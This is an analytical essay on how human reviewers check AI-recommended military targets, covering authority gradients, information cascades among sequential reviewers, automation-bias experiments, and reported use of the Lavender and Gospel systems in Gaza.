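Caspar and colleagues tested whether military life changes people's sense of agency, their feeling of being the author of what they do. Two men sat facing each other, and one could press a key to give the other a painful shock in return for a little money. The shocks were real, unlike those in Milgram's experiments. In some rounds the man with the key chose freely, and in others the experimenter told him which key to press. The men later swapped roles.

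People may give self-flattering answers when asked directly how responsible they feel, so the researchers used an indirect measure. A tone followed each key press, and the participant estimated the delay between the two. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so a shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency.

The first experiment compared 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students. The students' estimates were shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates hardly differed, because their sense of agency was already weak when they chose freely. The results were the same whether a uniformed officer or a civilian gave the orders, which suggests that being under orders mattered more than the rank of the person giving them.

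In the second experiment, 28 first-year cadets and 27 privates again showed little difference between free and ordered actions. Thirty senior cadets, who had about five years of training and the rank of lieutenant, showed a clear difference, as the civilians had. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses accountability, restores the sense of agency that military life weakens.

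This encouraging improvement appeared only when the lieutenants chose freely. Under orders, their time estimates did not differ significantly from those of the privates or the first-year cadets. Even with a free choice, the lieutenants' estimates did not differ significantly from the first-year cadets'. Under orders, the lieutenants' brains responded more strongly to the tone than those of the other two groups. The researchers interpret this as fuller processing of an action's outcome, though they acknowledge that education and other factors can affect it.

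The experiments compared different people at one point in time, so they cannot show that training caused the differences. They also cannot show whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse, because almost nobody disobeyed. Still, the results are a reason to care about how officers understand their job. A lieutenant who sees the review as a step in carrying out the colonel's plan may respond more like someone under orders than a lieutenant who sees the decision about the vehicles as their own.

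### The authority gradient

Aviation researchers use the term authority gradient for the difference in standing between two people that makes the junior less likely to object. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents and found that the captain was flying in more than 80 percent of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. When the captain flies, the first officer has to notice the captain's mistakes and speak up. Captains may also have taken the more difficult flights, so first officers' reluctance to object may not explain the whole imbalance.

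A captain and a first officer sit side by side and see the same instruments, but an analyst may be several ranks below the approving commander and has to describe evidence the commander has not seen.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. Simply Psychology reports that in a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, a senior doctor working with the researchers gave 48 children's resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 of them followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when the doctor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged each other poorly. The researchers did not deliberately vary the doctor's manner, so this is only an association, but it suggests that two commanders of the same rank may get very different amounts of honest advice.

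Juniors who object often do it indirectly. *Facing hierarchy* describes eight trainee doctors in obstetrics whose supervisor made a mistake that endangered a mother and her baby. Some only repeated the clinical facts, while others arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. An analyst might likewise say "the last image is six hours old" instead of "I don't think these are military vehicles." The analyst may consider this an objection, while the commander may hear only a routine update. If the strike kills civilians, the two may honestly disagree about whether anyone raised a concern.

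Training usually tries to solve this by teaching juniors to be more direct. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises medical training for putting the burden on the people with most to lose and overlooking how leaders keep their teams silent. The criticism applies equally to armed forces. A captain can practise challenging a colonel and still stay silent if the last captain who spoke up was publicly reprimanded.

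### What officers have to answer for

Armed forces often answer worries about deference by saying that officers are accountable for their decisions. Whether accountability helps depends on what officers are accountable for. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, and that is well informed and cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. When people know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own towards them.

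In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of automated advice. Participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not have the same effect.

Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability is most likely to encourage careful thinking when people don't know what their audience wants and the audience cares how they reach their decisions. A commander who says in the morning that the vehicles must be gone by noon removes the first condition, and one who asks only how many targets the cell has processed removes the second. The officers are still accountable, but they are under pressure to approve targets quickly.

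This pressure can be strong. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the vehicles are farm trucks, and suppose a mistaken strike would have a 5 percent chance of being traced to the analyst. The chance of blame for approving is then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If the commander is certain to blame the analyst for a delay, a purely self-interested analyst would object only if blame for a wrong strike would be more than 200 times as bad as blame for a late one.

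The numbers are illustrative, and most officers care whether they kill farmers even if nobody would find out. But an officer who wants to do the right thing should not have to work against the incentives every time. Threatening severe punishment for wrong strikes will not correct those incentives if nobody checks afterwards who was killed, because the chance of discovery is then close to zero. Speed is much easier to measure, since the software can record the minutes spent on each target automatically, while finding out whether the dead were civilians may take an investigation.

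### Petrov and the false missile warning

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of a person who refused to believe a military computer. Weggemans describes the night of 26 September 1983, when Petrov was monitoring a satellite early-warning system from a bunker near Moscow. The system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. If it was right, the missiles would land within about 20 minutes. Military protocol required Petrov to report incoming missiles, but he told his superior that the system had malfunctioned. He later called his decision a 50-50 guess. The superior replied "Got it" and passed the message up. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, not missiles.

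Petrov could act without proof because he held a position in which his judgement counted and was willing to use it while unsure. His superior relied on him to say what the warning meant, so he could report a malfunction as a fact without having to argue for it. He was also contradicting only the machine. His superior had not asked him to find missiles, and a false alarm was the best news anyone in the chain of command could have received. The analyst with the farm trucks faces a harder conversation, because the commander asked for targets and the analyst's objection removes one.

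Petrov later received an official reprimand for mistakes in that night's logbook rather than for the decision itself. The reprimand shows how a superior can punish an objector without mentioning the objection, because officers handling an emergency rarely keep perfect paperwork.

It is also easy to read too much into his story, because people remember him for being right. An officer who dismissed a real attack on a 50-50 guess would have a very different reputation, and reviewers who raised a sound objection but lost the argument usually don't become famous.

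### Korsak and the strike at Baghuz

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak objected to a strike after it had happened. He was an Air Force lawyer at the air operations centre in Qatar on 18 March 2019, when US aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, the last part of Syria that the Islamic State still held. The *New York Times* reported in November 2021 that the strike may have killed dozens of women and children. According to the newspaper, Korsak told units to preserve the video, reported a possible war crime to his superiors and pressed for an independent investigation. When that failed, he went to the Pentagon's inspector general and eventually to the staff of a Senate committee.

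The video mattered because Korsak needed evidence that nobody could later dispute. He also needed to know the rules well enough to say that they required an inquiry, and he needed someone outside his chain of command to turn to when it did not act. He had over two years, while an analyst reviewing a target that is about to move may have a few minutes. His efforts could not help the people at Baghuz, although an inquiry can make later strikes safer.

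In 2022 a Pentagon review concluded that the strike had not broken the law of war, but criticised how the military had reported and investigated it. Korsak's case for an inquiry did not depend on the strike being unlawful, because the purpose of an inquiry was to determine whether it was.

It is harder to establish whether objecting harmed Korsak. The *Times* reported that he told the Senate staff he was risking retaliation by writing to them. By 2026 he had retired, and Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quoted him calling for robust validation and human oversight of autonomous systems. His retirement does not show that anyone punished him. Gene Tate, who worked on the case in the inspector general's office, told the *Times* that he was forced out of his job after criticising the lack of action. Even without retaliation, few officers who doubt a target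 will be prepared to pursue the matter for two years. Whether they can object safely depends on protections that their own commander does not control.

### The legal adviser's influence

Korsak was a legal adviser, and lawyers are better placed than most subordinates to object. US law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice to commanders. Questioning a strike is also part of a lawyer's job, so a lawyer can routinely ask how anyone knows that the vehicles are military, while a commander may take the same question from an analyst as criticism of the system. An analyst reluctant to confront the commander can therefore take the doubt to the lawyer, who can raise it without having to claim that the software is wrong.

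A military lawyer can only advise, and the commander may approve a strike despite the lawyer's objection. Ignoring clear legal advice is risky for a commander, because an investigator may later ask about it. But if the lawyer advises that a target is lawful "if the intelligence is correct", the commander must still judge whether it is. The law protects the lawyer's freedom to speak, but it cannot guarantee that the staff will consult the lawyer early enough to affect the decision.

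Even a military lawyer's freedom to speak depends partly on how the most senior lawyers are treated. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who would be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. The removals gave every military lawyer a reason to wonder how superiors would receive honest advice, though a lawyer in a strike cell still had a duty to give it.

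The former Navy lawyer who wrote in Lawfare argues that the most meaningful step the United States could take would be to make reducing civilian harm an explicit objective for commanders in all operations. Staff select targets according to the commander's objectives, so an analyst who suspects that the vehicles are farm trucks would be helping the commander achieve a stated aim by saying so. The analyst would still have to contradict the list, but would no longer have to argue against the mission. Commanders would also have to judge their staff by the new objective, because an officer who knows that only the number of strikes counts will treat it as a formality.

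## Why several signatures may amount to one judgement

Armed forces can answer doubts about one reviewer by pointing to the others. The analyst may trust the software too much, and the targeting officer may not want to contradict a colonel, but the strike on the concealed vehicles still goes before a legal adviser and the approving commander. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues for this kind of separation, with one person finding an AI-recommended target and another authorising the attack. Talbert notes that US practice for dynamic targets already reflects this.

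Extra reviewers help a great deal if each makes a separate judgement. If four people each miss half of the wrong targets, and their misses are unrelated, only one wrong target in sixteen gets through. If the last three sign because the first did, half of the wrong targets get through with four signatures each.

### How people can agree without adding evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen among careful people. In its model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not what evidence they had. At some point the earlier decisions outweigh anything one person is likely to know, and it becomes sensible to follow them whatever one's own evidence suggests, which is called an information cascade. A decision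 made this way reveals nothing about the person's own evidence, so the next person is in the same position and follows too.

Their example is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper, and so has good reason to lean towards rejecting it. The consequences can be much more serious. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

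Nobody in the model is careless, short of time or afraid of a superior, so a cascade could form even in a staff without those problems.

Three people who decide separately and take a majority vote can be right more often than a hundred people deciding in a chain of this kind. If each person's own reading is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, while the formula in the 1992 paper gives a long chain about a 75 percent chance of settling on the right answer.

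### A worked example with an AI recommendation

Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate target has a 50 percent chance of being valid, that the AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and that each reviewer's own reading of the evidence is right 70 percent of the time. Assume also that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's mistakes and to each other's.

The system classes the vehicles as a valid target. It is nine times as likely to do so when the target is valid as when it is not, so the odds are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. The first reviewer opens the imagery and thinks the vehicles are farm trucks. A reading that is right 70 percent of the time divides the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33:

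9 ÷ 2.33 = 3.86 to 1, a probability of 79 percent.

If the target only has to be more likely valid than not, the first reviewer should approve it. A reviewer who saw missile launchers would also have approved it, so the second reviewer cannot infer from the approval what the first one saw, and still puts the odds that the target is valid at 9 to 1. The second reviewer therefore approves the target regardless of what the imagery seems to show, and so does the third.

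Suppose all three privately thought they saw farm trucks. If they had told each other, the odds would have been 9 ÷ 2.33³ = 0.71 to 1, a probability of 41 percent, and they should have refused. Instead, the commander receives a recommendation with three signatures, which looks stronger than the system's verdict alone but contains no more evidence.

This differs from automation bias because no single reviewer had enough evidence to show that the machine was wrong, although the group as a whole did. Training each reviewer to weigh evidence more accurately would not help, since each already weighed it correctly.

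*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1992 model to social media users who see the same AI credibility label on a news story. It shows that if the AI is at least as accurate as a user's own impression, the first user follows the label whatever their own impression, and so does everyone after. By the paper's measure, the AI verdict on the vehicles is worth about 2.6 human readings, so it takes three contrary readings to overturn it. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but each one is harder to correct. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, six reviewers would have to see farm trucks before their combined evidence outweighed its verdict.

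The cascade depends on reviewers passing on their decisions without their evidence. If the first two reviewers write down that they saw farm trucks, the third starts at 62 percent instead of 90, and their own reading then determines their decision. An analyst who records a doubt may allow a later officer's check to affect the outcome, even if the doubt does not stop the strike by itself. But targeting staff condense the folder before it reaches the commander, and a doubt that did not change anyone's decision is easy to cut.

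### Whether people follow as the model predicts

Experiments suggest that people follow others less readily than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments based on the 1992 model. Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others* quotes its main result, from 2,813 participants, that the average person went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) also found that people gave their own information too much weight.

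This stubbornness helps a group, because people who act on their own readings reveal them to others. But it would not stop the strike in the example, where the odds against the first reviewer's reading are 3.86 to 1.

Distrust of the AI might keep several signatures from amounting to one judgement. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression. Most people never followed the AI on its recommendation alone, while a minority trusted it enough to follow it at once. The Israeli personnel who were less willing to approve strikes recommended by a machine may resemble the majority.

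Even if both reviewers distrust the machine, only the first may provide a real check. Suppose the first reviewer thinks the system is right just 60 percent of the time, and so approves the vehicles only after seeing missile launchers. The second reviewer, who trusts the system equally little, knows that the approval depended on what the first reviewer saw. The first reviewer's reading and the system's verdict together outweigh the second reviewer's own reading, so the second reviewer should approve even after seeing farm trucks. Trust in a colleague has replaced trust in the machine, and the second signature still adds no check. Participants in the news experiment gave earlier users' judgements little weight, but an officer has better reason to rely on a trained colleague than a reader has to rely on a stranger's comment.

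### How certain a reviewer has to be

The reviewers in the example approved because "more likely than not" was enough for them. That standard treats a strike on farm trucks as no worse than letting a real missile launcher escape. If a wrong strike is *k* times as bad as a missed target, a reviewer should be at least *k* ÷ (*k* + 1) certain of the target before approving. A reviewer who considers a wrong strike four times as bad should require 80 percent certainty, and so would narrowly refuse the vehicles at 79 percent.

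Suppose the commander requires 85 percent. The first reviewer now refuses after seeing farm trucks and approves after seeing launchers, which would raise the probability to 95 percent. The next reviewer can learn from an approval, so the stricter standard has broken the cascade, but it soon forms again. After one informative approval, a contrary reading lowers the probability only to 90 percent, so the second reviewer approves whatever the reading. With a requirement of 95 percent, only the first two readings count. With a requirement of 96 percent, the first reviewer would refuse everything, because even a favourable reading would leave the probability too low.

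Pressure from superiors lowers the certainty that reviewers require, even if the written standard stays the same. Officers who know they will have to explain every delay have more to lose by missing a target. If they start to accept 75 percent certainty in practice, the reviewer who sees farm trucks signs again, and all the reviewers go back to repeating the AI's verdict. If they accept 40 percent, even three reviewers who pooled their readings against the AI's verdict would approve. An investigator might blame trust in the machine for these approvals, although the commander's impatience caused them.

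### What separate judgements cost

Suppose the same system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are wrong. The table gives the expected results if three reviewers, each still right 70 percent of the time, handle them in different ways. In every row except the first, the reviewers judge each target on their own evidence, without deferring to the system or to each other.

| How the decision is made | Wrong targets approved, out of 100 | Valid targets approved, out of 900 |
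|---|---|---|
| Everyone defers to the AI | 100 | 900 |
| The target fails only if all three think it is wrong | 66 | 876 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 30 | 630 |
| A majority of the three decides | 22 | 706 |
| All three must think it is valid | 3 | 309 |

Requiring all three to agree stops nearly every error but also refuses 591 valid targets. Majority voting stops 78 more errors than full deference and loses 194 more valid targets, or about 2.5 for each extra error stopped. Moving from majority voting to unanimity stops only 19 more errors and loses another 397 valid targets, or about 21 for each.

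A commander has understandable reasons to see independent review as a burden. Refused targets are on a list that everyone can see, and some of them may later fire on friendly troops, but nobody can identify the civilians who are alive because a reviewer refused a target. Separate reviews also take time: if each took 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets three times would take 1,000 hours of work.

But much of the loss comes from the decision rule and the reviewers' low accuracy. The rule in the second row rejects a target only if all three reviewers think it is wrong. It stops 34 errors and loses 24 valid targets, which a commander should accept if he thinks killing farmers is at least as bad as missing a launcher. If each reviewer were right 90 percent of the time, requiring all three to approve would let through 656 valid targets and almost no wrong ones.

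### When reviewers share evidence or responsibility

The figures in the table are for reviewers who make unrelated mistakes, but officers who look at the same material often make related ones. If all three misread a blurred image in the same way, they are in effect a single reviewer, and a rule of unanimity would approve 30 wrong targets instead of 3. The commander would have used three officers' time to get one judgement, and would probably feel more confident than the evidence justified.

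Reviewers who rely on the same display all lack whatever information the software left out. Assigning different people to find and approve targets does not solve that, so Talbert also wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations, other possible targets and uncertainty. Talbert concedes that separating the roles strains manpower and can add delay.

People may also check less carefully when others are checking too. A legal adviser may assume that the analyst has examined the imagery, while the analyst assumes that a doubtful target will fail at validation. Psychologists call the weaker sense of personal duty "diffusion of responsibility" and the reduced effort "social loafing". The other checker can also be a machine, and Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres.

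A modest drop in care can cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose each of the three reviewers takes less care because the other two are also signing, and so is right only 60 percent of the time. Majority voting would then approve 35 wrong targets and 583 valid ones. One careful reviewer working alone, who is right 70 percent of the time, would approve 30 wrong targets and 630 valid ones.

### Experiments with two-person crews

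Aviation researchers have directly tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated missions, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

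In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all the students, the average was 1.85 of six events missed and 3.25 of six wrong instructions followed. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the same result in an aviation psychology journal.

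If the partners had checked independently, and either could have prevented an error, pairs should have followed roughly 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25. That estimate is crude because it treats all students and instructions as alike. The study could have missed a small benefit, but a second independent check should have produced a large one.

The pairs were students with randomly assigned roles, so rank cannot explain the result. Social loafing may explain it, although Skitka did not test for that in this experiment. In an earlier experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka also cites a 1989 study in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

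Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. For target review, this suggests that training may help officers to question a wrong recommendation but not to notice what the software left out.

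Officers signing one after another differ from two students watching the same gauges. A legal adviser has different expertise from an analyst and looks for different problems, which should make their mistakes less alike. But the students could check the aid at a glance against instruments they knew to be perfect, and no targeting officer has anything so reliable. Automation bias also persisted in a parallel NASA study of professional pilots, but none of them worked alone, so the study cannot show whether a second pilot helped.

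### Groupthink and agreement among AI systems

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement over critical examination. It can produce the same row of signatures as a cascade. Reviewers in a cascade set aside their doubts because the earlier approvals look like evidence, whereas reviewers in groupthink keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to disturb the group. A commander can weaken a cascade by asking each officer what they saw, but this may not help if the officers would rather agree than answer honestly.

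AI can add to the apparent agreement, especially if a staff consults more than one system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs in three tasks. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice.

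The effect of a single dissent is encouraging, because it suggests that one clear objection can help others to think for themselves. But consensus can mislead people who review targets. Two targeting systems that use the same satellite feed, or were trained on the same labelled images, may both identify the farm trucks as missile launchers because they share a fault. A reviewer who sees both results could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

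In simulations by Lu and colleagues, groups stayed better informed when different people saw different AI signals than when everyone saw the same one. An armed force with two systems might therefore do better to give each reviewer a different one and have them record their judgements before comparing them. The systems would need to draw on different sensors or training data, since otherwise the reviewers could still see the same mistake.

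## When commanders demand more targets, as in Gaza

The best-documented case of pressure for more targets is Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240 in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army used AI decision-support systems to find many of the people and buildings it bombed, and some of the officers who handled the systems' recommendations later described the work to journalists.

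Most of the testimony is anonymous, and much of it comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), in the Washington Post, uses documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Some of the anonymous sources may have spoken to both +972 and the Post, so agreement between the articles is weaker confirmation than it seems.

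### A target factory before the war

For years the army kept a "target bank", a list of people and structures with exact coordinates. According to the Washington Post, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. The work was slow, and the army used up targets faster than it could find them. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of fighting in 2014 and after ten days in 2021.

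In 2019 the Israeli army set up the Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, later measured its success by the number of targets it produced. He said the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. That is 730 times the old rate, but it doesn't measure how many of the new targets were valid or worth attacking.

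One staff member in the division told +972 Magazine that they worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." The source did not mention a number that staff had to reach, but this pressure could have much the same effect as a quota. Rejecting a doubtful target lowers the count, and an officer who approves one is unlikely to hear about it if it was a mistake.

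Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, in February 2021. He had already written a book about the problem under a pen name, in which he called people a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. +972 Magazine notes that the book still left the decision to attack to a human. But an organisation that regards approval as a bottleneck will tend to treat review time as a delay, even when reviewers use it to find errors.

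The Washington Post reports that Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier.

The unit had previously let even junior analysts bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders told the newspaper that the emphasis on technology had eroded this practice. They said this was a significant reason the Hamas attack surprised Israel, because an experienced analyst who had found the group's battle plans could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Critics of a reorganisation tend to connect it to a disaster that follows, and the attack had other causes. But if they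 are right about the practice, junior analysts had lost a way to object before the army began producing targets at wartime speed.

The Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, according to its spokesperson. That is about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 war. The army publicly gave some of the credit to Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

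### Lavender and the sweeping approval

A second system, Lavender, recommended people as targets. According to +972 Magazine, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. The system had learned from data on known members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a militant could raise a person's score, as could changing phones or addresses often.

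In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find the address and establish that the person was there. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target for such bombing, whatever their rank. Most of them were junior, and Israel had not routinely tracked them. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army denies that such a list of people to kill existed. B., a senior officer who used the system, said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total depended on the threshold the army set for marking someone. The number of marked people who were attacked is unknown.

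About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to examine why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. Sources said the army in effect asked them to treat a marking as an order.

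A sample of that size is large enough for a reasonable estimate. With 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be three or four percentage points. At 90 percent accuracy, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with no affiliation to Hamas.

It is less clear what the staff counted as a correct identification. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives. The sample also tested whether people were affiliated with militant groups, while B. said most of the system's mistakes came from phones. A militant might give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family.

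The 90 percent figure is also hard to believe for the list at its longest, when it had 37,000 names. About 33,300 of them would have been correct, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but unless Lavender found nearly every fighter in the territory, some of the names counted as correct were not fighters. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

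B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on the remaining check for each target, dozens of times a day. He confirmed that the person was a man, and said it does not take long to recognise a male or female voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake, but this check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly. B. said that he added no value beyond a stamp of approval.

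B. also described pressure for more targets. He recalled being told, "Bring us more targets," and said, "They really shouted at us." The two most quoted details of the story, the 20 seconds and the shouting, therefore come from the same officer. Later accounts make the 20-second figure sound more widely supported than it is. A follow-up article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers", and a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, describes "many operators" approving targets that quickly. Other officers confirmed that they checked only whether a target was male, but the 20 seconds is B.'s own estimate.

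### How long a proper check would take

Checking Lavender's 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. If 100 of those soldiers had worked 12-hour shifts and done nothing but vet Lavender's names, they would have finished in about two hours at 20 seconds per name, or about 15 days at 30 minutes per name.

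| Time spent on each person | Total hours for 37,000 people | Shifts for each of 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.2 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 15 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 154 |

A third of the centre's staff could have spent half an hour on every name and finished the list in about two weeks. This estimate is rough because the same soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations and may have lacked the training for a more thorough check. Still, the army could have reviewed each name for longer if it had been willing to attack fewer people in the first weeks. Spending five hours on each name would have taken five months, so an army that wanted that standard would have needed a much shorter list.

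One of the officers defended relying on Lavender. He told +972 Magazine that a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but a junior militant was not, and that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. Armies do have to ration skilled staff. But when the target is a junior militant, the army loses less by waiting, and bombing a house with his family inside is harder to justify.

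The workload does not explain why B. spent only 20 seconds on each name either. At that speed, 60 checks take 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, but he could probably have spent several minutes on each name if the army had asked him to. His check was short because the procedure required him to confirm only that the target was male. Spending ten minutes on the same question would not have caught more of the wrongly marked men.

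### The army's denial and the dispute over the 20 seconds

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected these accounts in a reply to the *Guardian*. The IDF said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the system the newspaper described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and did not list confirmed militants whom the IDF could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

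The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University that +972 Magazine obtained, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and added that people make the final decisions. He said the army had used the software in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that it gave each person a score.

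The claim about independent examinations is harder to assess. The army described what its directives require, but officers can break a rule or be exempted from it. The officers who spoke to +972 said the army itself had approved the shortcut. A written order from October 2023 might settle this, but nobody has published one.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them. It still finds that the evidence points to the army using AI more for speed than accuracy. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two sides' accounts, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides therefore agree that the army produced many targets quickly, but disagree about how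 carefully anyone checked them.

In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The footnote cites only Dwoskin's article.

That article partly supports them. If vetting took between three minutes and five hours, 20 seconds cannot have been the rule everywhere. But the Washington Post also reports that at certain times officers only had to confirm that the target was male. One soldier told the newspaper that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output. Practice most likely varied between units and from week to week, and nothing in the article shows that B. was wrong about his own work.

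The officers also disagree about timing. E., another of the six, said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. The sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war, so if E. is right, the army may have attacked relatively few people after a check like B.'s. But another officer said that a few weeks into the war the army was entering everyone marked by Lavender into software that tracked when people were at home. Their accounts cannot establish how many people died after a 20-second check.

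Kahn and colleagues are more convincing when they point to commanders' decisions. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, similarly told +972 Magazine that people decided how the army used these systems. The quality of the checks still matters, because a low threshold puts more wrong names on the list, and a check that looks only at sex does not remove the men among them. Kahn and colleagues also equate the confidence levels with Israel's "established rules of engagement", although the officers describe rules that changed several times in the first weeks.

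### The argument inside the Israeli army

Israeli officers had argued about AI targeting for years before the war. The Washington Post describes a fierce debate at the top of the army over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny. An internal audit found that some systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. One person recalled that Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and that the software could not distinguish this use from conversations about fruit.

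Commanders also received reports that did not distinguish human analysts' findings from AI findings. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not know which findings were predictions. One former senior official was unsure that even the person preparing the report knew. Distrust of AI can protect against its errors only if people know when they are relying on it. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of AI recommendations than of human ones, but the researchers had told them which recommendations came from AI.

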